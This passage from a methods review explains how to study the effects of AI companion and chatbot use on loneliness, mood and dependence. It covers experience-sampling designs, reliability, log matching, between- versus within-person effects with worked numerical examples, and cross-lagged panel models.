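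Some "diary" studies don't sample daily life. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants shared screenshots of past conversations with their AI companions and could add notes about them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* didn't use daily entries because a key moment could have happened at any point in the relationship. This works well for studying turning points such as quarrels, but selected moments can't show how often quarrels happen or how the person feels on an ordinary day.

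At least six studies from 2025 and 2026 had AI users keep a diary in the stricter sense. Besides those by Volpato, Oh, Li and their colleagues, *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* followed 71 students, and *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (2025) had employees keep a daily diary. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of energy use, gave 11 regular chatbot users a short questionnaire on each of five days while software logged every message they sent. All six relied on daily or event-triggered entries. Very few studies, and perhaps none, seem to prompt chatbot users at random times throughout the day. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, calls for experience sampling of young people's chatbot use that is frequent enough to capture changes within each person.

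### Spacing the measurements

The interval between measurements should match how fast the outcome changes. As a rough guide, mood changes over hours, loneliness over days and dependence over weeks. One chatbot can affect these outcomes differently. The University of British Columbia article *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot Sam did not make first-year students less lonely but did appear to ease negative mood.

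Too long an interval can hide an effect completely. Suppose a chat raises someone's mood by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the remaining improvement disappears every two hours. After *t* hours, what remains is

$$\text{remaining improvement} = 10 \times 0.5^{t/2}$$

If a chat changes someone's mood by 10 points and the effect halves every two hours, 5 points remain after two hours, 2.5 after four and less than 0.2 after twelve. A researcher who asked about mood the next morning would conclude that chatting had no effect.

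For example, when one of the design students was more confident than usual on one teaching day, only about 14 percent of the difference remained on the next. If it kept shrinking at that rate, 2 percent would remain after two days, so a survey every other day would have missed almost all of the carry-over. Random error in the answers lowers such estimates, so the confidence may well have lasted somewhat longer.

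Frequent questions are mostly a waste when the outcome changes slowly. If dependence rises by 2 points a week and participants answer questions about it four times a day, it rises by only 0.07 points between one answer and the next. A researcher could still find the trend by fitting a line through all the answers, but would learn nearly as much by asking once a week. An analysis that tested only whether chatbot use predicts dependence at the next answer would find nothing. Participants also tire of repetitive questions and may stop answering.

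Participants' patience is limited, so a longer study generally has to signal them less often. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) compares a five-day study that sent 12 signals a day with a 56-day study that sent one. The short study recorded at least moderate stress about 0.7 times per person per day. The long one recorded at least some stress, a looser standard, about 0.25 times per person per day. Over their full length, that comes to roughly 4 stressful moments per person in the short study and 14 in the long one. Those in the long study were usually days apart. It could show whether stress grew over two months, but not how long a stressful moment lasted.

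One compromise is to measure in bursts. In *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, participants answered four randomly timed prompts a day in the first and fifth weeks of the study and none in between. Answers on the same day were typically about three hours apart, so the researchers could follow loneliness through the day. They could also compare two weeks a month apart, but they would have missed anything that rose and fell again in the three weeks between.

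### Questions that can track one person

Psychologists designed most questionnaires on loneliness and similar feelings to compare people with one another, and a questionnaire that does this well can still be bad at tracking change in one person. Similarly, a bathroom scale whose readings vary at random by a kilogram will rank a group of adults by weight almost perfectly, but it is little use to someone losing 100 grams a week.

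An answer at any given signal combines the person's usual level, their real departure from it at that moment, and random error. Within-person reliability is the share of the variation around a person's usual level that is real. If the researcher averages *k* questions about the same feeling, it is

$$R_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real change}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{real change}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k}$$

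where each σ² is a variance. For illustration, take three loneliness questions on a 100-point scale, with a variance of 400 between people's usual levels, 50 for real change from moment to moment, and 150 for the error in each question. Averaging three questions reduces the error variance to 50. If we compare different people at a single signal, 450 of the total variance of 500 is real, which gives an excellent reliability of 0.90. But if we follow one person over time, the 400 drops out, and the reliability is 50 divided by 100, or 0.50. Half of that person's apparent ups and downs are noise.

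To estimate within-person reliability, researchers need to ask at least two questions, and preferably three, about the same feeling at each signal. They subtract each person's average for each question from that person's answers, then check whether the differences rise and fall together. If someone feels lonelier, less connected and less understood than usual at the same signals, the changes are probably real, but if the three answers vary independently, the changes are mostly error.

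Many studies report only the less demanding kind of reliability, which doesn't show whether a question can track change in a person. *Daily loneliness and subjective well-being*, a study of older adults, reports an average internal consistency of 0.86 for its three daily loneliness questions. People's answers to the three questions tended to agree, but stable differences between people can produce most of such agreement. The answers also ran only from 1, "hardly ever", to 3, "often", so someone who chose 1 for all three questions could not later report being less lonely. The study also reports a stability over time of 0.73 for its single question on happiness. High stability isn't evidence that a question can track change, because a question would be perfectly stable if each person gave the same answer every day.

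If the outcome measure is noisy, the estimated effect of chatbot use is still right on average but harder to detect. Noise in the measure of chatbot use shrinks the estimate, by about half when within-person reliability is 0.50. In the diary study of medical students, roughly half of the variation in AI use was within the same person from day to day, which is a good reason to measure use daily. Some of that daily variation must come from students misjudging their minutes, which nobody checked against device records.

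Conclusions can also depend on which aspect of a feeling the questions cover. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when it was measured with a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The single question may be more sensitive to change, or the two may measure different things.

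The period a question covers matters as much as its subject. Typical momentary questions are "How lonely do you feel right now?", from *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Outcomes of a Mobile Adaptation*, and the statement "I feel understood by others right now", which *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* adapted from a version about the whole day. According to *Daily patterns of loneliness and binge eating and food addiction*, asking about the present moment reduces memory errors and preserves variation within a day that even an evening summary may lose.

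When asked how they felt over a whole month, people reconstruct an answer from vivid or recent moments, their current mood, and general beliefs about themselves, because they can't average hundreds of moments. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a comfort might remember feeling better after their chats than they felt at the time.

Shimgekar and colleagues had a timing problem when they used a standard stress questionnaire about the past month. Participants filled it in before the study and again after their fourth, eighth and twelfth sessions, about eight days apart. The later instructions asked how they had felt "recently" instead of over the last month, and participants answered straight after a chat. The researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered the later scores in both groups. A safer design would keep the wording the same and ask at a time unrelated to the chats.

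Recalled feelings are still worth collecting because people decide whether to open an app again or look for help based partly on what they remember. Recall can also capture one terrible night that every randomly timed prompt missed. But a difference between the average of someone's in-the-moment ratings and their recalled summary of the month doesn't by itself show that the person has changed.

### Matching answers to usage logs

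Researchers often ask people how much they use a technology, but the answers are inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use, mostly of phones and social media. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in logged use. Questionnaires on problematic use correlated even less with logged use, at 0.25, but this is weaker evidence of inaccuracy because a person can use something heavily without a problem.

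The average self-report was within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The other 46 were split evenly between too high and too low, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The direction of the error can also differ between duration and frequency of use for the same app. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), almost all TikTok users who misjudged how long they spent on the app guessed too high, while about two-thirds of those who misjudged how often they used it guessed too low.

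There is much less evidence on chatbots. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 455 members of the American public and from a separate group of students. Among the public, the correlation between estimated and recorded AI use was again moderate. However, the records covered only the Chrome browser, so someone who used ChatGPT mainly through its phone app would have appeared to overstate their use. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis, concludes that self-reports give a workable indication of how much people use ChatGPT. But it compared survey answers and logs only as groups, without linking them for any individual, so overestimates and underestimates could have cancelled out.

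It is also unclear how well people notice their own heavier and lighter days. Someone who always reports double their real use gets the amount wrong, but their answers still rise and fall with their use. Most published correlations compare people with each other, so they don't settle this.

Researchers can get chatbot logs without the company's help. European data protection law gives people a right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) had participants request theirs and donate them through a website. The exports in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) contained a conversation identifier, a timestamp, the student's text and the model's reply. Participants in *GPTFootprint* (2025) ran a small program on their own exports and reported only how many queries they had made, so no one else saw their conversations. A similar program could output only the time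 and length of each message, which would be enough for most experience-sampling studies.

People who donate logs may differ from people who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves to it. The paper is inconsistent about whether they were heavier or lighter users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is more reassuring. Among 767 established ChatGPT users, the 425 who agreed to donate their history from a survey website used ChatGPT about as much as the rest. But the researchers had already recruited all 767 for a study of their ChatGPT use, so the people most protective of their privacy were probably already missing from the sample.

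To join chat logs to survey answers, the researcher first groups messages into conversations, for instance by starting a new one after a gap of 30 minutes. For each survey, the researcher then calculates the minutes of use in a set period before the answer and the time since the last message. Both should be counted back from when the person answered, because someone may ignore a signal at 3:00, chat at 3:10 and answer at 3:30. The logs and answers also need to use the same time zone, since an error of an hour can make a chat that came after a bad mood appear to come before it.

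When participants report their use and a log also records it, the question and the log should cover the same period. In *Cyberoception* (2025), participants received five signals a day at random times and answered questions about their phone use over the previous 30 minutes, while the phone recorded their actual use. Logs can also help people explain their behaviour. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) sent participants about 15 signals a day for two weeks, then reconstructed individual phone sessions from records of apps, scrolls, clicks and typing. It then invited 19 participants to talk through what had happened in those sessions and why.

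Logs also have errors. They may omit deleted conversations and use of other chatbots or shared devices, and they don't show whether someone is reading a long reply or has left the room. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the researchers waited until the end of the study to ask for consent to collect the chats, because people might have talked to Replika differently if they had expected someone to read the conversations.

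### A four-week protocol

To study whether mood and loneliness differ after chatbot conversations, and whether dependence grows over a month, researchers could recruit adults who talk to a chatbot about personal matters at least several times a week. This would exclude most people who use ChatGPT for emotional support, but less frequent users would supply too few chats to analyse.

The random signals go out between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., one in each three-hour block and at least an hour apart. They run only in weeks 1 and 4, which limits the burden on participants and lets researchers compare how people feel after chats early and late in the month.

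| When participants answer | Surveys per person | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four random signals a day, weeks 1 and 4 | 56 | How lonely, connected to others and understood they feel right now; how pleasant and how tense they feel (all 0–100); whether they are alone |
| 15 minutes after a chat of at least five minutes, at most once a day, weeks 1 and 4 | Up to 14 | The same questions, then whether the chat was about something personal |
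| Every evening, weeks 1 to 4 | 28 | Since the previous evening: people they talked to in person, time spent with them, AI services used and estimated minutes on each |
| At the start and at the end of each week | 5 | Full scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic chatbot use |

The random and triggered surveys share questions and make up for each other's weaknesses. Someone who chats once a day during signal hours would get a random signal within an hour of the chat on about one day in three, or roughly five times in the two weeks. The triggered surveys would add as many as 14 more answers after chats, while about 40 random signals would come when the person hadn't chatted in the previous three hours. The person's answer to the last random signal before a chat also records how they felt beforehand, without their first having to recall something stressful.

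It makes sense to reuse scales from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, in the weekly survey so that the results can be compared with the trial's. The trial measured loneliness separately from contact with others, since how lonely people feel doesn't always match how much contact they have.

The researchers would collect these log fields, ideally without the text of the conversations:

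| Log field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Participant code, service and device | Links the records and exposes gaps, such as a missing phone app |
| Conversation identifier | Groups messages into conversations |
| Time of each message, with time zone | Places each chat before or after an answer |
| Sender and length of each message | Separates a quick question from a long exchange |
| Topic category, assigned on the participant's own device | Separates personal from practical use |
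| Model version and memory setting | Shows whether the chatbot changed during the study |
| Time of each signal and of each answer | Allows an exact match with the chats |

If the software can't detect when a chat on a phone ends, participants can open the triggered survey themselves, as those in the study by Volpato and colleagues did. The logs would then show after which conversations they had skipped the survey.

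On the last day, participants also estimate their average loneliness and daily minutes of chatbot use over the four weeks. The researchers can compare the loneliness estimate with the momentary answers and the usage estimate with the logs to see how far each person's memory of the month differs from the records made during it.

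## Separating change within a person from differences between people

The four-week protocol would produce about a hundred answers from each person. Researchers could use them to compare heavy users of chatbots with light users (a between-person effect), and each person's heavy days with the same person's light days (a within-person effect). Finding that heavier users are lonelier doesn't imply that people are lonelier on days when they use chatbots more, or vice versa, and the two effects can even have opposite signs.

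People who often take painkillers are in more pain than people who rarely do, yet each of them usually hurts less after taking one. Lonely people might likewise use a chatbot more than others do, yet feel a little better on the days they use it most. The opposite is just as possible. The heaviest users might be sociable people who enjoy new technology, while each of them chats most on evenings when their friends are busy and they feel lonely.

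Between-person and within-person effects can have opposite signs in real data, though the effects are often small. Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024), in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, give examples from their group's experience-sampling studies of Dutch adolescents. Those who used Instagram with close friends more than other adolescents also felt closer to their friends (a standardised effect of 0.17). But the adolescents felt slightly less close than usual when they had used it more than usual (−0.07). For social media use and distraction, both effects were positive, at 0.48 between people and 0.18 within them. The two effects can also be similar in size. In *Disentangling between- and within-person associations of psychological distress and mental well-being*, an experience-sampling study of university students, the association was −0.36 between people and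 −0.43 within them. Researchers therefore have to estimate both effects, because they can't reliably infer one from the other.

### Nine days from three people

In an invented example, three people each report their minutes of chatbot use and their loneliness on three days. The association between use and loneliness can have a different sign within each person than it has between people.

| Person | Minutes of use | Loneliness | Mean use | Mean loneliness |
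|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 20 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20, 30, 40 | 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 | 30 | 4 |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 6.5, 6.0, 5.5 | 50 | 6 |

The slope of a regression line is the sum of the products of the two variables' deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in use. For the between-person slope, we use only the three pairs of personal means. The average of the mean uses is 30 and the average of the mean loneliness scores is 4, so

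$$\text{between} = \frac{(-20)(-2) + (0)(0) + (20)(2)}{(-20)^2 + 0^2 + 20^2} = \frac{80}{800} = +0.10$$

Someone who averages ten minutes more a day than another person is one point lonelier. For the within-person slope, we measure each day from that person's own mean. All three people have the same deviations, so each contributes the same sums:

$$\text{within} = \frac{3 \times [(-10)(0.5) + (0)(0) + (10)(-0.5)]}{3 \times [(-10)^2 + 0^2 + 10^2]} = \frac{-30}{600} = -0.05$$

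On a day with ten more minutes of use than usual, each person is half a point less lonely.

A researcher could instead put all nine days into one regression and ignore who reported them. The regression would then measure each day's deviations from the overall means of 30 and 4. Person A's three days contribute 45 + 40 + 25 = 110 to the sum of products, B's contribute −5 + 0 − 5 = −10, and C's contribute 25 + 40 + 45 = 110. The squared deviations in use add up to 1,400 + 200 + 1,400 = 3,000.

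$$\text{pooled} = \frac{110 - 10 + 110}{1{,}400 + 200 + 1{,}400} = \frac{210}{3{,}000} = +0.07$$

This slope describes neither the difference between the three people nor the change in any of them. A researcher who relied on it would advise them to cut their use by ten minutes and expect their loneliness to fall by 0.7 points, but all three were 0.5 points lonelier on days when they used the chatbot less.

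The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two. Of the 3,000 in the denominator, 2,400 comes from differences between people and 600 from differences between days, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled slope is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. The weights depend on who is in the sample. If the three people had averaged 25, 30 and 35 minutes, with both underlying slopes unchanged, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8 and the pooled slope would be −0.02. Two studies of the same phenomenon could report opposite results only because one recruited a more varied group of users.

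### Estimating both slopes together

The usual remedy is a multilevel model, a regression for data with several observations per person. It estimates a general pattern together with how far individuals depart from it. To separate the two effects, the researcher splits use into each person's mean and the daily deviation from that mean, and enters both:

$$L_{ti} = \beta_0 + \beta_B(\bar{U}_i - \bar{U}) + \beta_W(U_{ti} - \bar{U}_i) + u_{0i} + u_{1i}(U_{ti} - \bar{U}_i) + e_{ti}$$

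- $L_{ti}$ is the loneliness of person $i$ on day $t$, and $U_{ti}$ is that person's chatbot use on the same day.
- $\bar{U}_i$ is person $i$'s mean use over the study, and $\bar{U}$ is the mean for the whole sample.
- $\beta_0$ is the expected loneliness of someone with average use, on a day when they use the chatbot as much as they usually do.
- $\beta_B$ is the between-person slope and $\beta_W$ is the average within-person slope.
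- $u_{0i}$ is how much lonelier or less lonely person $i$ generally is than their mean use would predict.
- $u_{1i}$ is the difference between person $i$'s own within-person slope and the average one.
- $e_{ti}$ is whatever remains unexplained on that day, including error in the answer.

For person C's lightest day, the model gives 4 + 0.10 × (50 − 30) − 0.05 × (40 − 50) = 6.5, which matches the table. The $u$ and $e$ terms are all zero in this example, which would never happen with real people.

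The term $u_{1i}$, called a random slope, allows the change in loneliness that goes with an extra ten minutes to differ from person to person. The model then estimates how widely the slopes vary, instead of fitting the same slope for everyone. If the slopes were normally distributed with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 95 percent of people would have slopes between −0.15 and +0.05. About one person in six would be lonelier on heavier days, even though the average person would be less lonely on those days.

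Before fitting any slopes, researchers usually calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of a variable's total variance that comes from stable differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. If it is close to 1, people hardly vary from day to day and there is little within-person change to study. In the three-person example, the intraclass correlation for use is about 0.8. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, found 0.46 for Dutch adolescents' social media use in the hour before each survey prompt. The remaining 54 percent of the variance combined real change and measurement error, which the intraclass correlation can't separate.

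The intraclass correlation of 0.46 also helps to show how many answers are needed to estimate a person's usual level. If the answers are treated as independent, an average of three has a reliability of about 0.72, and an average of fourteen about 0.92. A between-person slope based on three answers per person would therefore be noticeably distorted.

### Why subtracting the sample's mean is not enough

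Researchers often "centre" a variable by subtracting a mean from it, and the choice of mean matters. Subtracting the sample-wide mean does not separate change within a person from differences between people. In the example, taking 30 minutes off all nine days moves every point the same distance to the left and leaves the pooled slope at 0.07. Yaremych (2021) explains in *Centering categorical predictors* that a multilevel model with a predictor centred on the sample-wide mean is equivalent to one with the raw predictor.

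Enders and Tofighi (2007), in *Centering Predictor Variables in Cross-Sectional Multilevel Models*, borrow the phrase "uninterpretable blend" for the resulting slope. They found papers in leading psychology journals that did not state which kind of centring the researchers had used. The size of the error varies, because a multilevel model without the split weights the two slopes differently from an ordinary regression and gives more weight to the within-person slope as the number of observations per person grows. In a simulation with 300 workgroups of 40 employees, Enders and Tofighi got −0.31 for the blended slope of well-being on working hours and −0.29 for the pure within-group slope. That difference hardly matters, but a reader who sees only the blended slope cannot tell whether it is close to the within-person one.

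Subtracting each person's own mean has a drawback too, because it removes every difference between people. In a trial that assigns people to one of two chatbots, researchers can't adjust for how much each person sleeps by using only deviations from that person's mean, since everyone's deviations average zero. In another simulated analysis, Enders and Tofighi estimated the effect of workgroup size on well-being while trying to adjust for working hours. The estimate was −0.165 with hours centred on the sample-wide mean, which does adjust for them, and −0.096 with hours centred on each group's mean, which doesn't. They conclude that researchers should choose the centring that suits their question, not the one that fits the data better. Adding each person's mean as a separate predictor, as in the equation above, also solves the problem.

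Slow change also makes gradual harm hard to measure. If someone's chatbot use and loneliness both rise over a month for unrelated reasons, both will tend to be above that person's averages on later days, so the daily deviations will be correlated. Researchers can remove this drift by adding the day or survey number to the model. But if chatbot use causes lasting loneliness a little at a time, the drift is the harm they are trying to measure. The loneliness would build up across days of light and heavy use alike, so comparing those days would barely reveal it.

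Valkenburg and colleagues consider within-person methods more valid than between-person ones because a media effect is by definition a change within a person. This argument is convincing for effects that appear within hours or days. For slower harms, it holds only if the study lasts long enough for the change to happen, and a four-week study would miss a change that took a year. Person C's high average loneliness could be why C started using a chatbot, or the result of a year of using one. The between-person slope may therefore include a real long-run effect, mixed with every other difference between heavy and light users.

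### When the average describes few people

Even a perfectly estimated within-person slope is an average over people. Whether it applies to each of them depends on ergodicity, which the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought to his field's attention in 2004. If a hundred people each roll a fair die once, their results will look much like those of one person who rolls a die a hundred times, but only if the dice are all alike and don't change as they are rolled. *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* (Johannes, Masur and colleagues, 2024) summarises the equivalent conditions for a psychological process, which must have the same structure in every person (homogeneity) and keep that structure over time (stationarity). Findings about a group carry over to its members only when both conditions hold, and they rarely do for human behaviour.

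The best-known evidence on media use comes from *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020). The researchers sent 63 Dutch pupils aged 14 and 15 six signals a day for a week, asking how happy they felt at that moment and how long they had spent on social media in the past hour. The pupils answered 2,155 times, about 83 percent of the signals. On average, they were not significantly happier or unhappier after using social media. The researchers then let the association between use and happiness differ between pupils and estimated it for each one. After passive use, such as reading messages or looking at posts, 46 percent felt better and 10 percent felt worse. For the other 44 percent, the correlation was between −0.10 and 0.10, which the researchers count as little or no association.

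The researchers suggest that previous studies found small effects because they averaged over people who react in different ways. This explanation calls for caution, partly because the 10 percent amounts to about six pupils. They found significant differences between pupils in two of the six sets of models they tested, which covered social media in general, Instagram and WhatsApp. With about 35 answers per pupil, the standard error of a pupil's correlation is roughly 0.17, so one pupil's data can't support a cutoff as fine as 0.10. Multilevel models reduce this problem by pulling noisy individual estimates towards the average, but they don't remove it.

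A more basic objection from Johannes and colleagues is that effects nearly always vary from person to person, so finding variation is no surprise. They add that counting how many participants fall on each side of a cutoff describes only that sample. They also think an average near zero is more likely to come from many effects close to zero than from large benefits and harms that cancel out.

They propose using the standard deviation of the slopes to estimate the range of effects in the population. For five extra minutes of passive Instagram use, Beyens and colleagues had found an average change in happiness of 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation between pupils of 0.24. The range that should include 95 percent of people is then

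$$0.06 \pm 1.96 \times 0.24 = -0.41 \text{ to } 0.53$$

On these figures, 22 percent of people have an effect more than 0.3 points away from the average, but fewer than one in 10,000 gains or loses a full point, which Johannes and colleagues use as an example of a threshold for practical importance. That threshold is very demanding for five minutes of use, though. If the effect kept adding up, someone who lost 0.2 points every five minutes would be more than a point less happy after half an hour. The range of effects is also uncertain, because the estimated variance of the slopes, 0.06, has a standard error of 0.04.

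In their reply, Valkenburg and two colleagues, who had all worked on the original study, agree that some variation is noise and that adding random slopes almost always improves a model's fit. They point to their later study of 387 adolescents, who each received 126 signals over three weeks. The average effect of passive browsing on well-being was zero. The effect was close to zero for 60 percent of the adolescents, negative for 20 percent and positive for 20 percent, but few of the individual effects were statistically significant. In the same study, social media use was followed by more distraction in 76 percent of the adolescents, so the average effect on distraction described most of them fairly well.

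If these groups are real, adolescents should stay in them over time. Pouwels and colleagues followed 297 of the adolescents through a second three-week round six months after the first. General levels of well-being were stable between rounds (a correlation of 0.73), but the effects of social media on each adolescent's well-being were not (0.11). The correlations for effects on self-esteem and closeness to friends were 0.25 and 0.05. About half of the adolescents moved to a different group for well-being, and only 3 percent showed a negative effect on well-being in both rounds.

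A Covid lockdown separated the rounds, and the researchers asked about social media use slightly differently the second time. Some of the instability must also be estimation error. The first round had about 97 answers per person, so each person's correlation has a standard error of about 0.10, while the estimated effects had a standard deviation of only 0.07. On a rough calculation, that much error would halve the correlation between rounds even if nobody had changed. It doesn't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.11, so the effects themselves probably changed for many adolescents.

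A few weeks of data are a poor basis for labelling anyone as permanently vulnerable. The same caution applies to the dependency profile that Kirk and colleagues found in 23 percent of their participants, because they sorted people by individual trends and measured separation distress only once a week for four weeks. Their randomised comparison of how common the profile was under warm and cold models is more reliable, because errors in sorting individuals need not bias the result toward either model.

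### What the Character.AI survey can support

The distinction also helps in interpreting surveys that question people only once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, gave one ten-minute questionnaire to 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. The 237 users mentioned earlier who donated their chats belong to this sample. The researchers averaged answers to six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging into a well-being score. They measured how intensively people used chatbots by combining daily time, the number of chatbots used, and answers to questions about emotional connection and daily routine.

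More intensive users reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), but the 12 percent who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity (−0.48). Companionship was also associated with lower well-being when Zhang and colleagues classified people by how they described their relationship with a chatbot (−0.32) or by the share of companionship in their donated chats (−0.27). In the analysis of donated chats, however, the association between intensity and well-being was close to zero.

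Zhang and colleagues report that companionship was more strongly linked to low well-being among intensive users. The gap widens with intensity because more intensive users with other main purposes reported higher well-being, while companionship users reported about the same well-being at any intensity. The slope of well-being on intensity was 0.30 among people with other main purposes and 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically flat, among companionship users. The result for disclosing personal matters is more worrying. That slope was 0.08 among other users and 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 among companionship users, so companionship users who confided more reported lower well-being. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers classified people by their relationship descriptions.

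The survey gives good evidence that people who use Character.AI mainly for companionship are, as a group, worse off than its other users. The size of the difference depends on what else the analysis includes. The coefficient was −0.48 in a model that held intensity constant, and −0.22 in one that instead included the number of friends and relatives people could confide in.

The survey does not show why the groups differ. Companionship with a chatbot may lower well-being, people who feel bad may seek it out, or something else, such as having few close friends, may lead to both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge reverse causation and unmeasured differences between users. The survey also cannot show what happens when one person chats more than usual. A survey of persons A, B and C would find that heavier users are lonelier, even though all three feel better on their heavier days. Similarly, the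 favourable result for intensity could appear even if every user felt a little worse on heavier days. With one observation per person, no statistical adjustment can separate differences between people from changes within a person. A one-off survey may even mix the two, because anyone who answers for an unusual day or week reports their normal level plus a temporary deviation from it.

*Living with AI Companions* used the same well-being questions in both of its surveys of Character.AI users, and reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction. Changes in people's stated purposes are harder to measure, because respondents chose one main purpose in the first survey but rated four purposes separately in the second. The researchers had good reason to change the question, since many people had several purposes, but the new question could explain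 a difference between the two answers. Even with identical questions, establishing the order of events would need a separate analysis.

### Which decisions need which effect

Much of the confusion in public debate comes from using one kind of effect to answer a question that needs another.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Whom to offer support | A between-person association, causal or not |
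| Whether an app should suggest a break on unusually heavy days | The average within-person effect of a heavier day, if it is causal |
| Whether to set the same daily limit for everyone | The causal effect of the limit, and how widely it varies between people |
| Whether to set different limits for different people | Person-specific effects that last for months |
| Whether to restrict companion apps or require a different design | The long-run causal effect of the app or the design |

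The Character.AI survey is directly useful for the first of these decisions. A charity that wants to reach isolated adults could reasonably look for them among companionship users, whether or not chatbots contributed to their isolation. It should expect to misidentify many people, since the survey's main model explained only about 14 percent of the variation in well-being.

Automatic warnings can compare a person's use with their own usual level or with a fixed threshold, and the choice affects who gets flagged. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that people reported more loss of interest when they used fewer apps than was normal for them. People who habitually used few apps did not report significantly more loss of interest than others. An alert based on a fixed number of apps would therefore flag many people who always use few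 apps and miss someone whose use had fallen from a high level to an ordinary one. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it tried to detect trouble from usage logs by flagging everyone above a fixed number of minutes.

Advice and limits need stronger evidence because they rely on changing someone's use to change how they feel. A within-person association is better evidence for this than a comparison of different people, since it holds constant everything about a person that doesn't change during the study, such as personality or upbringing. But events on a particular day can still affect both use and feelings. A quarrel, for example, can make someone both lonely and keen to talk to a chatbot.

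Lawmakers considering companion apps need to compare life with the app to life without it over months or years. A daily within-person slope can't provide that comparison, even if it is causal. A chatbot might comfort people on each day they use it and still leave them with fewer friends after a year. The daily data would then make the app look beneficial, and lawmakers would still need to weigh the lost friendships. An ordinary survey of users and non-users covers the right time span but compares people who chose to use the app with people who chose not to. A long randomised trial also compares different people, but chance decides which of them get the app.

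## Which comes first: chatbot use or the harm

A year-long randomised trial would be expensive, so much of the evidence on changes over months comes from repeated surveys of the same people, who use chatbots as they please. This evidence is hard to interpret because lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and chatbot use may also make people lonelier. Researchers can at least check whether use predicts later loneliness, whether loneliness predicts later use, or both.

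### The cross-lagged panel model

Researchers usually do this with a cross-lagged panel model, a pair of regressions in which each variable depends on both variables at the previous survey. For the loneliness $L$ and chatbot use $U$ of person $i$ at survey $t$, the equations are

$$L_{ti} = \alpha_L + a_L L_{(t-1)i} + b_L U_{(t-1)i} + e_{ti}$$

$$U_{ti} = \alpha_U + a_U U_{(t-1)i} + b_U L_{(t-1)i} + d_{ti}$$

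The α terms are constants, and $e$ and $d$ are the unexplained parts. The autoregressive coefficients, $a_L$ and $a_U$, measure how strongly each variable predicts itself at the next survey. The coefficients of interest are the cross-lagged ones, $b_L$, which links earlier use to later loneliness, and $b_U$, which links earlier loneliness to later use. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 medical journal articles that found more than 90 percent of the models for two-way relations were of this type.

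The model in effect tests whether, among people who were equally lonely at the last survey, the heavier chatbot users are lonelier at this one. But people with the same score on one day may differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose two people both score 5 in January. One usually scores 6 and was having a good week, while the other usually scores 4 and was having a bad one. By May both are back to their usual scores. If people who are usually lonelier tend to use chatbots more, the person who went from 5 to 6 is probably the heavier user, and the model will count the rise as an effect of chatbot use.

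We can calculate the size of this false effect in an invented case. Let half the variance in both use and loneliness come from permanent differences between people, and let those permanent parts correlate at 0.6. The other half is random fluctuation, and neither variable has any effect on the other. Loneliness then correlates with itself at 0.5 from one survey to the next. Use and loneliness correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, whether they come from the same survey or from different ones. With both variables standardised, the coefficient for use predicting later loneliness is

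$$b_L = \frac{r_{U_1L_2} - r_{L_1L_2}\,r_{U_1L_1}}{1 - r_{U_1L_1}^2} = \frac{0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.16$$

The coefficient in the other direction is also 0.16, so a researcher would wrongly report that chatbot use and the harm each increase the other. A bigger sample would only make this false result more statistically significant.

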